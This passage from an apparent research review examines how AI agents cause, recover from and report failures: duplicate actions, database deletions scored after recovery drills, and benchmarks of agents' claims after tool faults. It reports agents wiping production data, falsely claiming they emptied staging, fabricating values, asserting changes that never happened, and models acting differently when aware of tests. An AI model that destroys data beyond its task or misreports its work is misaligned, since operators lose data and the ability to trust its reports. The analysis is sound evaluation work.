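That experiment also compared three widely used runtimes, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, with a minimal one. All four had similar duplicate rates, from 26% to 30%, and the choice of runtime explained at most 3% of the variation. A runtime can still increase duplicates, however, since automatic retries raised the duplicate rate of every model Li tried them with.

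A safeguard against duplicate actions can cause more of them. Li added a layer that checked for the effect before any retry and told the model about the check. With late requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked a human operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The model apparently relied on the check, which couldn't detect the late request. Agents also duplicated fewer actions when a tool offered no way to check (13%) than when it did (about 30%), because without a check they usually asked the operator.

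Waiting before checking is a poor substitute for keys when delays vary widely. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a runtime that waited an hour before checking got 84% of runs right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. A runtime that attached keys to every action got 94% of runs right, and the average run took 1.5 simulated minutes.

Li also tested an ideal runtime that knew about every request still in flight. With the original tools, it reached only 87% across all faults tested, mostly because it couldn't prevent duplicate delivery. An ordinary runtime reached 99% once every tool accepted keys and the runtime attached them.

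Xu's runtime had the advantage of a target that already accepted keys and could answer queries about past actions. In LIMBO's original services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accept a key. For the other nine, even a runtime with Xu's ledger and reconciliation couldn't prevent a duplicate if the network delivered a request twice.

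## Scoring the damage that remains after a database restore

Ledgers and idempotency keys keep an agent from repeating an action, but they don't help if the action was a mistake, such as deleting the wrong table. The harm depends on whether anyone can get the table back. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu therefore score only the loss that the database's own recovery mechanisms can't undo. Vieira and Madeira's 2003 benchmark also ran a recovery after each injected mistake, but it didn't involve agents.

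In the first of the study's two parts, scripts make the mistakes and no language model takes part. In the second, small models make mistakes while working on hazardous tasks. The researchers, who develop a database tool called LibreDB Studio, publicly registered their hypotheses in October 2026, before the main runs.

### One mistake from start to finish

The test data belongs to a fictional shop with a production area and a staging area. Every 50th row of each production data set is a "canary", a row under legal hold that nobody should delete or alter.

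One of the 22 scripted mistakes drops the orders table inside a transaction and then tries to roll back. On MySQL, the test goes like this:

1. The test program loads the shop and records its data, accounts and settings. The orders table has 8,005 rows, about 160 of them canaries.
2. The script begins a transaction, drops the table and rolls back. MySQL commits a drop immediately, so the rollback does nothing.
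3. The program compares the database with the recorded state and finds that the table is missing.
4. The program runs a recovery drill. If nobody has prepared a backup, MySQL has no way to undo the drop. If there is a backup, the program restores it and replays the log of later changes up to the mistake.
5. The program compares the states again. If any canary is still missing or altered, the mistake counts as a permanent loss.

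This mistake causes permanent loss only if there is no backup. On PostgreSQL, the rollback in step 2 brings the table back, so nothing needs repair.

The comparison in step 5 is the oracle. Before the runs, Kaya and colleagues damaged every engine in known ways to confirm that the comparison would detect the damage.

They ran the scripts on four relational engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and MariaDB, a close relative of MySQL. They combined each mistake with up to five sets of permissions and filters, with and without a backup, which gave 792 combinations. Sixty of these didn't apply. The program ran a drill for each of the other 732 and repeated 142 of them ten minutes after the mistake, for a total of 874 drills. The delay made no difference on these engines.

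### With and without a backup

The table shows the results for an agent with the engine's default permissions.

| Engine | Mistakes that caused a permanent loss without a backup | Mistakes that caused one with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

None of the four engines could undo a committed mistake without a backup. The dropped table in the example was the only mistake whose outcome differed between engines.

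The backups followed each vendor's minimum instructions. The PostgreSQL backup was a copy of all of the database server's data and an archive of its log. The MySQL and MariaDB backups were each an export of the shop's databases and a log of later changes. The SQLite backup was a copy of the database file.

These backups brought back every canary, but Kaya and colleagues treat this as a check that the vendors' instructions work, not as an estimate of how often a restore succeeds. The test program made each backup just after loading the data, and no customer placed an order between the backup and the mistake, so the drill had no later work to preserve. In a real shop, restoring the SQLite file would erase every order placed since the backup. GitLab also lost six hours of data in 2017 by restoring an older copy.

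One scripted mistake created a superuser, an account with full control of the server. The account survived the restore on MySQL and MariaDB because the export of the shop's databases didn't include accounts. The PostgreSQL restore removed it. The researchers don't count the surviving superuser as a permanent loss, since no canary was missing, but someone using it could do far more harm than the loss of a few rows. They didn't test a full export or a physical copy on MySQL or MariaDB, and they advise operators of both to check the list of accounts after a restore.

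### Mistakes made by agents

In the second part, the agents could run database commands, list tables and submit a final report, with a limit of 15 turns. The prompts didn't mention the hazards. In one task, the disk was 95% full and the agent had to free space. In another, it had to reset a corrupted staging area without touching production.

Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials on nine engines, including document stores, a search engine and a message queue. The main comparison used 12 tasks in three wordings, with four models and three random seeds, or 432 trials per engine. The table gives the number of trials with a loss under default permissions and without a prepared backup. The last column leaves out trials that lost only rows from a backup copy of the orders table.

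| Engine | Loss before recovery | Loss after recovery | Loss of original rows after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 |

Permanent loss ranged from 0% on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. ClickHouse had the most losses before recovery and Cassandra the fourth most, but after recovery these two had the fewest. A benchmark that counted losses only before recovery would have ranked both engines among the most dangerous.

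### Why some deletions can be undone

By default, Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops a table or empties one with TRUNCATE. The agents nearly always lost data in one of these two ways, so the snapshots could bring it back. Recovery undid 82 of 83 losses on Cassandra, including those in the trials with restricted permissions. The exception was an UPDATE that altered rows in place. Cassandra takes no snapshot before it updates or deletes individual rows, so more losses would have been permanent if the agents had made more mistakes of that kind.

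ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, and the UNDROP command can restore it during that time. ClickHouse has no documented undo for emptying a table or deleting rows. The drills ran seconds after the mistakes, so the count of 17 permanent losses holds only if somebody notices a dropped table within eight minutes. In one of the 17 trials, the agent renamed the orders table and never changed the name back. All the rows were intact, but the shop's software would no longer have found them.

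The other seven engines had nothing comparable in the setup that Kaya and colleagues tested. PostgreSQL can restore its data to an earlier moment from archived logs, but archiving is off by default. OpenSearch can't save snapshots until an administrator sets up a place to store them. Kafka's administration interface can't restore a deleted topic, which is Kafka's equivalent of a table.

Valkey, which keeps its data in memory, has a command called FLUSHALL that deletes everything. With the default settings, FLUSHALL also overwrites the saved copy on disk with an empty one. If an administrator has turned on Valkey's log of commands, someone can remove the FLUSHALL from the end of the log and load the rest to recover the data. The researchers tried this once in a separate test, and it worked.

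### What the loss figures include

In 215 of the 392 agent trials with a permanent loss, the originals survived and the only canaries lost were in a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of these, the agent was following its instructions literally. It was instructed to remove everything except a list of tables that the shop used, and the copy was not on the list. The other 61 came from the task about disk space.

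A customer whose order is still in the main table has lost nothing yet, though there is a case for counting these trials because the shop may need the copy later. When only original rows are counted, Valkey had the highest loss, at 11%, followed by MySQL at 7%.

The same distinction changes how effective restricted permissions seem. Kaya and colleagues also gave the agents accounts that could change rows but, on most engines, couldn't drop or empty tables. On PostgreSQL, trials with a permanent loss fell from 59 to 22, but trials that lost original rows stayed at 21. On MySQL, trials with a permanent loss fell from 66 to 30, and trials that lost original rows fell from 31 to 29. The restrictions mainly protected the backup copy. Some agents that couldn't drop or empty a table deleted its rows instead, in 6 of 36 trials of the disk-space task on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. On Cassandra,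 switching to row deletions might even make recovery harder, because the database doesn't take a snapshot before them.

MySQL's figure is probably too high for another reason. By default, MySQL keeps a binary log of changes, which an engineer can replay to rebuild the data if the log goes back far enough. The test program loaded the shop with logging turned off and cleared the log before every trial, so there was nothing to replay. On a real server that still has its whole log, an engineer might recover everything.

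Valkey's figure depends on how the researchers arranged the data. A Valkey server has numbered databases, and every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put production. In 38 of the 57 trials with a loss, the agent was supposed to clean up or reset staging but emptied the data without first switching databases. In 23 of these, it used a command that empties only the current database, so production would have survived if it had been in another database. In the other 15, the agent used FLUSHALL, which empties every database on the server, so putting production in another one would not have saved it.

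Kaya and colleagues also added the recovery results for Cassandra and ClickHouse late, after seeing the first results. The recovery step in the agent trials had done nothing, which affected only these two engines because the others had no undo to run. The researchers reset both engines, replayed the agents' commands from 194 trials with losses, and then ran the recovery. The replay reproduced the original damage in all but one case, so this is a reasonable fix. But the agent trials tested recovery on only two of nine engines, and never from a prepared backup.

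The score can also miss damage, because only one production row in 50 is a canary. In one task, agents had to fix a revenue report that kept failing. In 19 of 612 trials, they deleted production orders without touching a canary, so the main score recorded no loss.

### What the study can say about engines and models

The study's results don't single out the database engine as what decides the damage. Under default permissions, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials depending on the model, about as wide as the range between engines. Each engine was also tested on only 36 combinations of task and wording, and repeating one with a different seed nearly always gave the same outcome, so the trials are less independent than their number suggests. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for MySQL runs from 7.2% to 25.0%.

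The four main models had between 8 and 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Under default permissions, they completed only 8% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, 22% on MongoDB and 26% on Valkey. The agents may therefore have lost few original rows on MongoDB partly because they couldn't write a working command. Lack of skill didn't protect the data on Valkey, where a one-word command can empty a database. In a smaller set of trials, a model with 35 billion parameters was more competent than the smaller models in its family but lost canaries about as often.

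Four of the seven registered hypotheses did not meet their criteria. The researchers expected at least 30% of the scripted mistakes to have different permanent effects on different engines, but only 1 of 21 did. They had meanwhile narrowed this part to four relational engines, which made differences less likely. They also failed to show that more than a quarter of damaging trials would end without an accurate report, or that agents would follow malicious instructions hidden in the data equally often on every engine. The last of the four went largely untested because the situation it concerned never arose.

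Two of the three successes depended largely on the study's design. Backups eliminated permanent losses in a test that had no changes after the backup for a restore to erase, and accounts that could not change the schema prevented schema mistakes better than a keyword filter did. The third success was the finding that attempted damage varied more between engines than between models. That evidence became inconclusive when Kaya and colleagues looked only at the hazardous tasks and corrected some gaps in how they counted attempts.

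The scripted drills and the account of what each engine can undo are more useful than the ranking of engines, because an administrator can change most of the settings involved. The study also doesn't test deletions like those at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, where agents removed the infrastructure under the database.

### DBA-Bench and stronger models

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models as agents in 106 scenarios, each requiring them to diagnose and repair a fault in a running PostgreSQL database. A run succeeds if the agent respects safety constraints and measurements show that the database has recovered or the fault is gone.

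Six general-purpose models and two specialised agents based on GPT-5.5 reached the required outcome in 19.6% of 848 runs and passed safely in 12.4%. The best passed safely in 17.9% of runs, compared with 93.4% for a human database administrator. These results are from July 2026, so newer models may do better.

"Recovery" here means that a faulty database is healthy again, which an agent might achieve without reversing a change or restoring any data. Kaya and colleagues, who consider DBA-Bench the closest earlier work to theirs, report that it has no recovery drills. Chen and colleagues do restore the database from a snapshot before every run and check the result, but they do this to give each agent the same starting point. A safe pass is therefore evidence that an agent can repair a live fault without breaking the rules, but not that anyone could undo the damage from the other runs.

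*DiagDBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers two database systems with 454 expert-annotated test cases. It also focuses on diagnosing and repairing faults, and performance tuning is optional.

### Whether the agents reported the damage

Before anyone can restore lost data, they have to know what is missing. For 739 trials of the four main models where something had gone wrong, Kaya and colleagues compared the agents' final reports with the measured changes. In 123 of these trials the agent gave no report, almost always because it had used up its 15 turns.

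Of the 616 reports that agents did write, an automatic check flagged 49 as omitting or denying the damage. The researchers read those 49 and found 23 accurate, which leaves 26 faulty reports (4.2%). Including the trials with no report, 149 trials (20.2%) lacked a usable account of the damage. Both figures are minimums, because the researchers didn't reread the 567 reports that had passed. The check generally accepted any report that named the changed table or other object, even if it described the change wrongly.

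Allowing more than 15 turns might have prevented many of the missing reports. The faulty reports are fewer but could mislead whoever has to repair the damage. In nine Valkey trials, the agent reported that it had emptied the staging database when it had emptied production. In another, it added that production "was not affected". An operator who believed these reports would have had no reason to restore production, and on Valkey the next automatic save could overwrite the last good copy. The researchers advise operators to identify what needs restoring by comparing the state of the database before and after, instead of relying on the agent's report.

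## What agents say after a tool has failed

To repair a failure, people first need to know what happened, and often the agent's own report is the only account available. Kaya and colleagues found that an agent can empty one database and report that it emptied another. Users also depend on these reports in less serious cases, such as checking whether a booking went through or a refund reached the customer. In several experiments from 2026, researchers made a tool fail and then compared the agent's claims with the facts.

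### Wrong answers by type of fault

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each task had a known correct answer and an alternative way to reach it if a tool failed. The researchers ran every task three times without a fault and three times with each applicable fault type, out of nine, which made 90 clean and 525 faulted runs per model.

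After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, a retry had a 50% chance of working. The other six faults persisted, so the agent had to find the data elsewhere or admit that it couldn't get it. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one. It labelled an answer a "fabrication" if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value, and an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The table covers the 2,100 faulted runs.

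| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
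| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Every agent fabricated most often after partial success, a fault in which the tool returns incomplete but plausible data and no error message. One agent received half the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. Even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of these runs. When data was actually missing, the rate was probably higher than the rate in the table, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault the data was unchanged, for example because the result had only one row and couldn't lose half.

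Across all faults, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs, Llama 3.1 70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% versus 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often. Agents with similar success rates after a fault can therefore differ widely in how often they mislead users. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, whose rates may differ.

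The paper doesn't report how often the agents gave wrong answers in the clean runs, so some of these errors may be unrelated to the faults. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only what the faulty call returns. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

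"Fabrication" is a harsh word for the revenue answer, because the agent added up the rows correctly and received no error message. Kaynar and colleagues themselves call the cause "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data at first contact and builds its answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where the fault was partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulted call at most once. Repeating it would have returned the same kind of bad data, so the agent had to notice the problem and find another source.

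### Checking the answer before the user sees it

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks an agent's final answer, mostly with ordinary code. The code rejects the answer if none of its main values appear in the tool outputs. It also recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If the answer fails a check, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

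With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor also advises the agent during the run, using a stronger model than any of the four agents, so some of this gain may not come from checking the final answer. An earlier version had a language model judge whether the answer was fabricated, instead of comparing the values. This worked poorly, rejecting 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

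The monitor helped much less with partial success, where fabrications fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activates only after an error appears, and in 224 of the 324 runs it never did. Its recalculation can't reveal the missing revenue, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. A check has to go back to the source of the data to catch this mistake.

### A success message with nothing saved

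Kaynar and colleagues graded the values in an agent's answer. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, also tested whether agents report changes that never happened. They recorded 1,191 faulted runs by five models in the airline and retail environments of τ-bench, and used a task only if the same model had first solved it without a fault. One of their four faults works like this:

1. A customer asks to change a flight, and the agent sends the change to the reservation tool.
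2. The fault blocks the change, but the tool still returns "status: success".
3. The stored reservation keeps the old flight.
4. The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed.

This is the reverse of a lost acknowledgment. The agent can discover the problem by looking up the reservation. If it does so before step 4, it makes its claim despite having seen evidence against it. Otherwise, it has only repeated what the tool reported.

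The main analysis has 141 runs with this fault, one for each usable combination of model and task. He and colleagues count a run as relying on the fault if the agent treats the change as real in a message or a later action. The paper gives the timing of the evidence as percentages for each model, and the run counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that relied on the false success |
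|---|---|---|
| Before it first used the result | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Of the 101 runs in which the agent relied on the false success message, 44 contained evidence against it. The evidence came before the agent first relied on the message in 17 of these runs. In the other 27 it came after the agent had already made its claim, so the total of 44 overstates how often agents disregarded the evidence. Agents that hadn't yet seen the unchanged reservation relied on the success message every time.

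The models differed sharply in how often they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna read the unchanged reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false success in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it in 30 runs and relied on the false success in all of them. The researchers also removed an interface cue to read the reservation back, in 115 paired runs with four of the models. Without the cue, the number of runs with such a lookup fell from 61 to 18, and none of the 18 made it in time. The number that relied on the false success rose from 76 to all 115.

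Skipping the lookup is not always careless, because the tool's contract stated that a success message meant the change was saved, and looking up every change takes time and money. The benchmark can't measure how often real tools falsely report success, because the researchers caused every false report in it. The lookup is easier to justify for a flight change than for a routine note on a customer's file.

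By the end of the run, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late no longer stood by the false claim, whereas 14 of the 17 that saw it early still did. He and colleagues distinguish withdrawing a claim from repairing its effects, and the benchmark doesn't measure repair. For example, a customer who booked a hotel after hearing that the flight had changed would still have the booking after the agent withdrew the claim.

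A reviewer who reads only the record of a run can miss the same errors as the agent. He and colleagues adapted AgentRx, a program that diagnoses failures from such records, by giving it information about each fault. It detected 93% of the cases of reliance when contrary evidence appeared before the first use and 90% when it appeared afterwards, but only 9% when it never appeared. A second agent that monitors the first could have the same difficulty unless it can query the reservation system itself.

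### False success and false failure

An agent can also report that a change failed when it is already in place. This error can do as much harm as a false report of success. A user who believes it may repeat a payment, or restore a backup unnecessarily and erase later work.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, made a tool report success when a change was missing from the stored state, or failure when it was present. Wang then scored the agent's final claim against that state. The agent could check the result against authoritative evidence in only half of the runs, and everything else stayed the same.

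Across 144 matched pairs, the ability to verify lowered the share of wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% interval 18.1 to 37.5). The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang attributes the zero to GPT's more cautious reports, which already avoided these wrong claims. Such caution protects the user from a false statement, but somebody may still have to find out what happened.

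Wang combines false successes and false failures in one measure, so the experiment doesn't show which is more common or which kind of error verification is better at preventing. Wang also gives only the difference between the two conditions, not the error rate in each.

In a smaller test of partial success, the tool completed only part of a change but reported having done more. Verification raised the share of correct final claims by 51.9 percentage points, though with just 27 pairs the interval runs from 25.9 to 77.8. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor had reduced fabrications after partial success by only about six points. The two studies used different tasks and different checks. Wang's agents could get evidence about the actual state, while the monitor could compare the answer only with what the tools had already returned.

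### Results reported without running a tool

Agents sometimes report a result even though no tool has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, looked for this in runs by 13 mostly older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. It happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

Much of the problem comes from the software around the model. In 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model made no tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run without executing the request. The user then received the result the model had predicted, as if a tool had returned it. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling method. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of the models' honesty.

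An unsupported report can be convincing. Three people judged a sample of agent runs against short descriptions of the tasks, without the correct results. Gurram's program, which checked the tool calls and values, disagreed with the majority of these reviewers on 18 runs. In eight of those, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, and the reviewers had accepted it.

### Lying, overlooking and never looking

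Lying means saying something one believes is false. Most of these tests compare an agent's claim with the facts, which can show that the claim is wrong but not whether the agent believed it. SaaStr's charge that the Replit agent "lied" about the rollback has the same weakness.

SSCBench comes closest to separating the cases because it records when the evidence reached the agent. In 84 of the 101 runs that relied on a false success, the agent had no contrary evidence when it first did so. In the other 17, it might have known that the success was false. But an agent can receive evidence and fail to notice what it means. Another fault introduced by the benchmark changed the date of a return flight so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. Agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs that the researchers could evaluate, although the contradiction was visible to them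 each time. Oversight could also explain some or all of the 17 runs.

Two of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments also suggest that agents often fabricate because they fail to notice missing data. When agents had to act without writing out their reasoning first, correct answers stayed at about 45.5% but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The researchers think that reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice incomplete data. They also told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. This cut fabrications after a permission error from about 15% to 6%, but after partial success they rose from 38% to 40%. Such an instruction can help when an agent knows it lacks the data, but does little if the agent hasn't noticed that anything is missing.

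A test for lying would have to establish separately what the agent believed. The MASK benchmark comes closer to this by measuring whether pressure can make a model assert things it believes to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 95.4% on MASK. But MASK doesn't test reports after a tool failure. An equivalent test for SSCBench could pause the run before the agent reports to the customer and ask the agent what the reservation system now contains.

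### Figures from system cards

Developers publish some evidence about inaccurate reports in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. The most recent rate directly related to reports of completed work comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, the rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

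That is a large improvement, but a rate for code summaries is only indirect evidence about what an agent reports after a failed tool call or a rollback. The rate also covers only one developer's models, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's or Google's.

The same card describes failures in Anthropic's everyday use of Mythos 5, based on 886 real sessions. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An agent that does this may never detect that its report is wrong, so these failures are closer to failing to check than to lying. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

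In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert claims it knew to be false when the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) called for it. A company that instructs its agent to reassure customers might therefore get false reports even if the agent has checked the stored state.

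Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The rate of honest reports in such tests could therefore be higher or lower than in ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

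## What a reliability claim that covers recovery would have to report

A lack of observed failures is weak evidence of reliability unless the test could have exposed them. The table compares the main cases by the claim or assumption, the available recovery path, whether anyone had run that path before relying on it, and what the check compared.

| Case | Claim or assumption | Recovery path | Run beforehand? | What the check compared | Who had to recover |
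|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 | Four ways to recover the database | A snapshot in staging | Only from production to staging | Nothing before the outage | GitLab's staff |
| GitLab's migration job | New migrations are reversible | Down script | Yes | The schema, but no rows | Developers |
| Five data systems, 2014 study | The system survives an error | Error handlers | Often not | No common check | The program |
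| Replit | A rollback won't work | The platform's rollback | No test reported | No comparison reported | Platform |
| DataTalks.Club | Nightly snapshots will be there | A snapshot only AWS could reach | Never from start to finish | A row count, with no earlier count | Platform |
| PocketOS | Volume backups will be there | A copy held by Railway | No test reported | No comparison reported | Platform |
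| Rabanser and colleagues | Models handle technical failures well | Repeating a call | Yes, but agents saw few errors | Task success | Agent |
| Sah and colleagues | An agent that can do a task may not recover from a fault in it | Retries, keys or a check | Yes | Final state and a log of effects | Runtime and service |
| Xu | Preventing duplicates is not the same as recovery | Ledger, keys and reconciliation | Yes | Effects recorded by the target | Runtime |
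| Kaya and colleagues | The vendors' backup instructions work | Built-in undo or a backup | Yes, in 874 drills | Protected rows, accounts and settings | Database and its administrator |
| He and colleagues | "The flight has changed" | Looking up the reservation | In some runs | The agent's claim and the stored reservation | Agent |

The platform made recovery possible in all three deletions by coding agents. Kaya and colleagues observe that instructions failed to stop the agent each time, and that a layer beyond the agent's reach saved the data. These incidents are evidence about the platforms and agents' advice, but show very little about how well agents repair damage.

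In the experiments by Sah and colleagues and by Xu, much of the result depends on the runtime and the service. The agent's decisions matter more in He and colleagues' test, where the agent can look up the reservation before telling the customer anything.

The most careful checks come from simulated services, where researchers could count every effect. Some companies in the table compared a schema or a row count, and the others have no reported check. GitLab's current daily restore is a better check because it runs queries on a restored copy of the production database.

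### A minimum report

The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators should test recoverability in any system that acts on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* proposes a trial protocol that scores changes to stored state and the duty to recover it, as well as the quality of answers. The cases in the table suggest that a report should include at least the following.

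| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model, runtime, retry policy, permissions, services and backup settings |
| Faults | Each type of fault, its timing, and evidence that it occurred |
| Success | The share of tasks completed without a fault, and the conditional recovery success rate (CRSR) for each fault |
| State afterwards | What the oracle compared after a rollback or restore, including other people's later work |
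| Effects | Duplicate, missing and unresolved effects, counted separately |
| Losses | Time to notice, time to recover, and how much recent data is gone |
| Irreversible actions | How many the agent took, and how many a person approved first |
| The agent's account | How many final reports were accurate, wrong or missing |

Testers may need the vendor's permission to name the system. Kaya and colleagues left out Microsoft's SQL Server because its licence requires written approval to publish benchmark results. Vieira and Madeira had much the same problem in 2003. A buyer may therefore have to run some of these tests privately.

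Testers also need evidence that each fault happened. Xu did not directly record whether responses in the first trials were lost or late, and had to run a second experiment with better records. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests of partial results, the supposedly incomplete data was sometimes complete.

The claim would have to report results separately for faults before, during and after a change, because an average depends on the mix of faults. In UndoBench, naive retry scored 77% when the fault came before the change, 0% when it came during the change and 43% when it came after. An equal mix would give an average of about 40%. If 80% of faults came before the change and 10% at each of the other times, the average would be 66%, although the agent would be no better. With separate figures, a buyer can calculate an average for the mix of faults in their own systems.

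A count of duplicates alone would favour an agent that always gives up after a timeout. Such an agent never charges anyone twice, but it lets some subscriptions lapse. Sah and colleagues therefore also define a missing-effect rate, the share of runs that end with at least one required change missing. Xu keeps unresolved outcomes separate from successes and failures, which is sensible because somebody still has to investigate them.

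He and colleagues recorded whether the agent had seen evidence against its claim, and the report on the agent's account should also do so. Faults with and without an error message need separate figures too, because the agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study fabricated most often when there was no message.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) already reports several of these items. In one test, the researchers killed and restarted the process that stores an agent system's records. It recovered in 4.5 seconds, with 16 transport errors and no gaps in the reconciled records. The researchers also reread 283 records that the system had confirmed as saved. They caution that one local experiment doesn't guarantee durability everywhere. The test is good evidence about the storage layer, but a full report would also have to cover what the agent did and what it told the user.

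### A small change in the headline

Suppose an agent completes 95% of its tasks when nothing fails, a fault occurs in 5% of tasks, and the CRSR is 47%. If faults are equally likely in easy and hard tasks, and a task that would have failed anyway still fails, then

overall success = 0.95 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.47) = 92.5%.

The 47% is close to UndoBench's main result for small models. The other two inputs are illustrative, and real values could be very different.

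Out of 10,000 tasks, 500 have a fault, and the agent would otherwise have succeeded at 475 of those. It fails to recover in 53% of the 475, or about 252 tasks. These failures lower the headline success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, but they make up a third of the agent's 752 failures.

| Tasks with a fault | CRSR | Overall success | Unrecovered tasks per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 94.5% | 50 |
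| 5% | 47% | 92.5% | 252 |
| 20% | 47% | 84.9% | 1,007 |
| 5% | 97% | 94.9% | 14 |

The last column counts only tasks that would have succeeded without the fault. Raising the CRSR from 47% to 97% prevents about 238 failures but adds only 2.4 points to overall success. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, the 95% interval around a score of 95% is roughly ±3 points, so the improvement could easily go unnoticed.

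Rabanser and colleagues' fault-robustness ratio would also be high here, at 92.5/95, or 0.97, even though the agent fails to recover more than half the time. The ratio is correct, but it is high because most tasks in the calculation had no fault to recover from.

The 252 failures may also be worse than ordinary ones. If every fault is a lost acknowledgment, something outside the agent, such as a customer's bank balance, has already changed in each failure. Some may need only a quick correction, while others may involve a second charge or a missing order. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so the failure count is a poor guide to total harm.

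### How many drills are enough

Showing that a recovery path rarely fails takes many drills. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 60 drills without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%, so the recovery path could still fail about once in 20 attempts. To show with the same confidence that recovery works at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 drills without a failure. If one drill fails, the total needed rises to 473.

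Repeating a drill doesn't always add an independent result. UndoBench has 240 pairs for each combination of model, framework and method, but they come from only 12 tasks. If all 240 recoveries had succeeded, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate. But if every seed of a task gave the same outcome, there would be only 12 independent results, and the bound would be 22%.

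Most cases lie somewhere between. A common approximation for the effective number of results is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how closely runs of the same task agree, from 0 to 1. With 240 runs, 20 per task and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 23.

Running enough tests also takes a long time. A team that runs one drill every quarter would need 15 years to complete 60. A team that tests a restore every night would need about ten months to complete 299, and the software would probably change during that time. Quarterly drills can't establish a low failure rate, but they are still worthwhile because they can find faults that nobody had thought to look for.

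### Objections to scoring recovery

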